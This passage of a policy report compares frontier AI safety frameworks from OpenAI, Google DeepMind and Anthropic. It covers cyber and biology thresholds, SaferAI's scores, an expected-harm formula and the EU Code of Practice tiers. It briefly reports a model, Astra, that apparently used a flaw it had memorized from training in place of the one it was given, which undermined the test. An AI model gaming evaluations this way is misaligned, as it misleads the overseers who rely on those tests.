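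Irregular, an outside laboratory, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while the Critical threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's result could have supported an argument against the Critical label, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

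OpenAI set numerical thresholds for its Critical tests in biology but acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. One new test measures how well a model predicts the effect of changes to a human protein. The company set a provisional threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The company expects to change both the method and the thresholds as it learns more. This is a reasonable use of a provisional value because readers can see the number, its source and the result.

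### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. It defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It also set out graded levels of security and of controls on release. The framework did not yet match these safeguards to capabilities, but the company planned to do so as it came to understand the risks better.

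The second version, in February 2025, filled part of this gap by recommending a security level for each critical capability. But the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It argued that such measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

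Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether to set a threshold for a similar danger.

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold in that version is met when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This focuses on the outcome that matters, but does not specify how much help is enough or how much harm is severe. OpenAI's threshold describes what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI without reaching any Google DeepMind threshold.

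They also found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other companies. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had postponed choosing one in an earlier policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0.

All three companies make some allowance for less careful rivals. OpenAI's clause lets it reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the government's summary of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded an intolerable risk included no such exception.

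### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI went further than METR and graded the twelve frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion.

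| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also involve judgement, and they measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic's score predates its February 2026 rewrite.

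Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, likewise found that frameworks rarely use explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' commitments were also loosely worded, with phrases such as "may consider" used even for steps as important as pausing development.

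A clearer commitment would specify numbers for both the condition and the response in Karnofsky's if-then formula. For example, a developer could promise that once a model can answer a given share of questions about making pathogens, its protections will withstand a given number of hours of expert testers trying to get around them. The figures might be wrong at first, but anyone could see whether the developer had kept the promise.

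### Thresholds in units of harm

Anterola and colleagues want companies to share a minimum threshold, so that none gains by choosing a weaker one. For misuse, they propose to translate each company's wording into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They compare this figure with and without AI, then multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections.

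In an invented example, criminals attempt a five-step attack 1,000 times a year, and each success does $2 million of damage. If each step works half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.1% of the time (0.5^5) and the expected annual harm is $62.5 million. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 7.8% of the time (0.6^5) and the expected harm rises to about $156 million, of which roughly $93 million is due to AI.

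With a $100 million limit on extra harm, the developer could offer the model publicly, but it could not publish the weights if doing so tripled the extra harm to about $280 million. A modest improvement at each step more than doubled the harm, because an attack has to succeed at every step. A threshold based on any single step could miss this increase.

The method's weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They also assume, for illustration, how much AI helps and how much harm each kind of release allows. A company that chose its own inputs could probably get the answer it wanted, so an independent body needs to set them.

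They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. But for automated AI research, where they measure the pace of progress instead of harm, they found a minimum that fits the wording of all three leading companies.

### The case for broad wording

Anthropic had stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because they changed so often, and OpenAI's tests also become outdated quickly. In the Astra report, OpenAI retired both tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because recent models did too well on them. Astra then got a perfect score on a public replacement, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another it had memorized.

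Threats change as well. OpenAI's beta framework treated self-improvement as part of autonomy, and version 2 made it a separate category. A company that had promised in 2023 to use the same tests for three years would now be measuring the wrong things.

The objection to vague thresholds is that nobody can show a company has failed one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI applied a loosely worded threshold to its own model, to its considerable disadvantage. But that depended on the people in charge choosing the cautious interpretation, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the company preferred a convenient one.

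Immature science also doesn't explain all the gaps. Stelling and colleagues suggest it may explain why even the best practices score only 39% on analysing risks. But governance, which companies can copy from older industries, has the highest combined score and the largest gap between that score and the median. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although they could hire auditors without better tests of what models know.

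Companies could also publish numerical thresholds and still revise them. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds for many of its tests, but it published the new biology thresholds at the same time as Astra's scores. If it published thresholds before testing, it could still replace tests that were no longer useful, and outsiders would know whether it had changed a threshold after seeing the results.

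### Risk tiers under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns some of these voluntary practices into a way of complying with the AI Act. If the developer of a model with systemic risk signs the safety chapter, it must send the EU's AI Office a framework. In it, the developer must define tiers for each systemic risk, explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the choice. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria.

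The Code lets each developer define its own tiers, but they must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in March 2025, but a signatory to the Code cannot drop it by amending its own policy.

If a signatory's tiers are too vague, the AI Office can ask for more information and, if that is insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then request changes, require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's access to the market or impose a fine, but it cannot write the tiers for the company. Because the Code is voluntary, a fine would have to be for a breach of the AI Act. Officials would need to show that, because its framework was vague, the company failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code's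 requirement that tiers be "measurable" gives them a better basis for showing this than anything in the Seoul commitments.

Companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The new framework relies on legal compute thresholds, while the *Preparedness Framework* does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI considers the two together to describe its practices. To enforce the halt rule, a regulator would first have to establish whether the rule is part of the framework that the law covers.

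Astra has also reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels. If OpenAI uses these levels as its tiers under the Code, it now has to define a third level above Critical.
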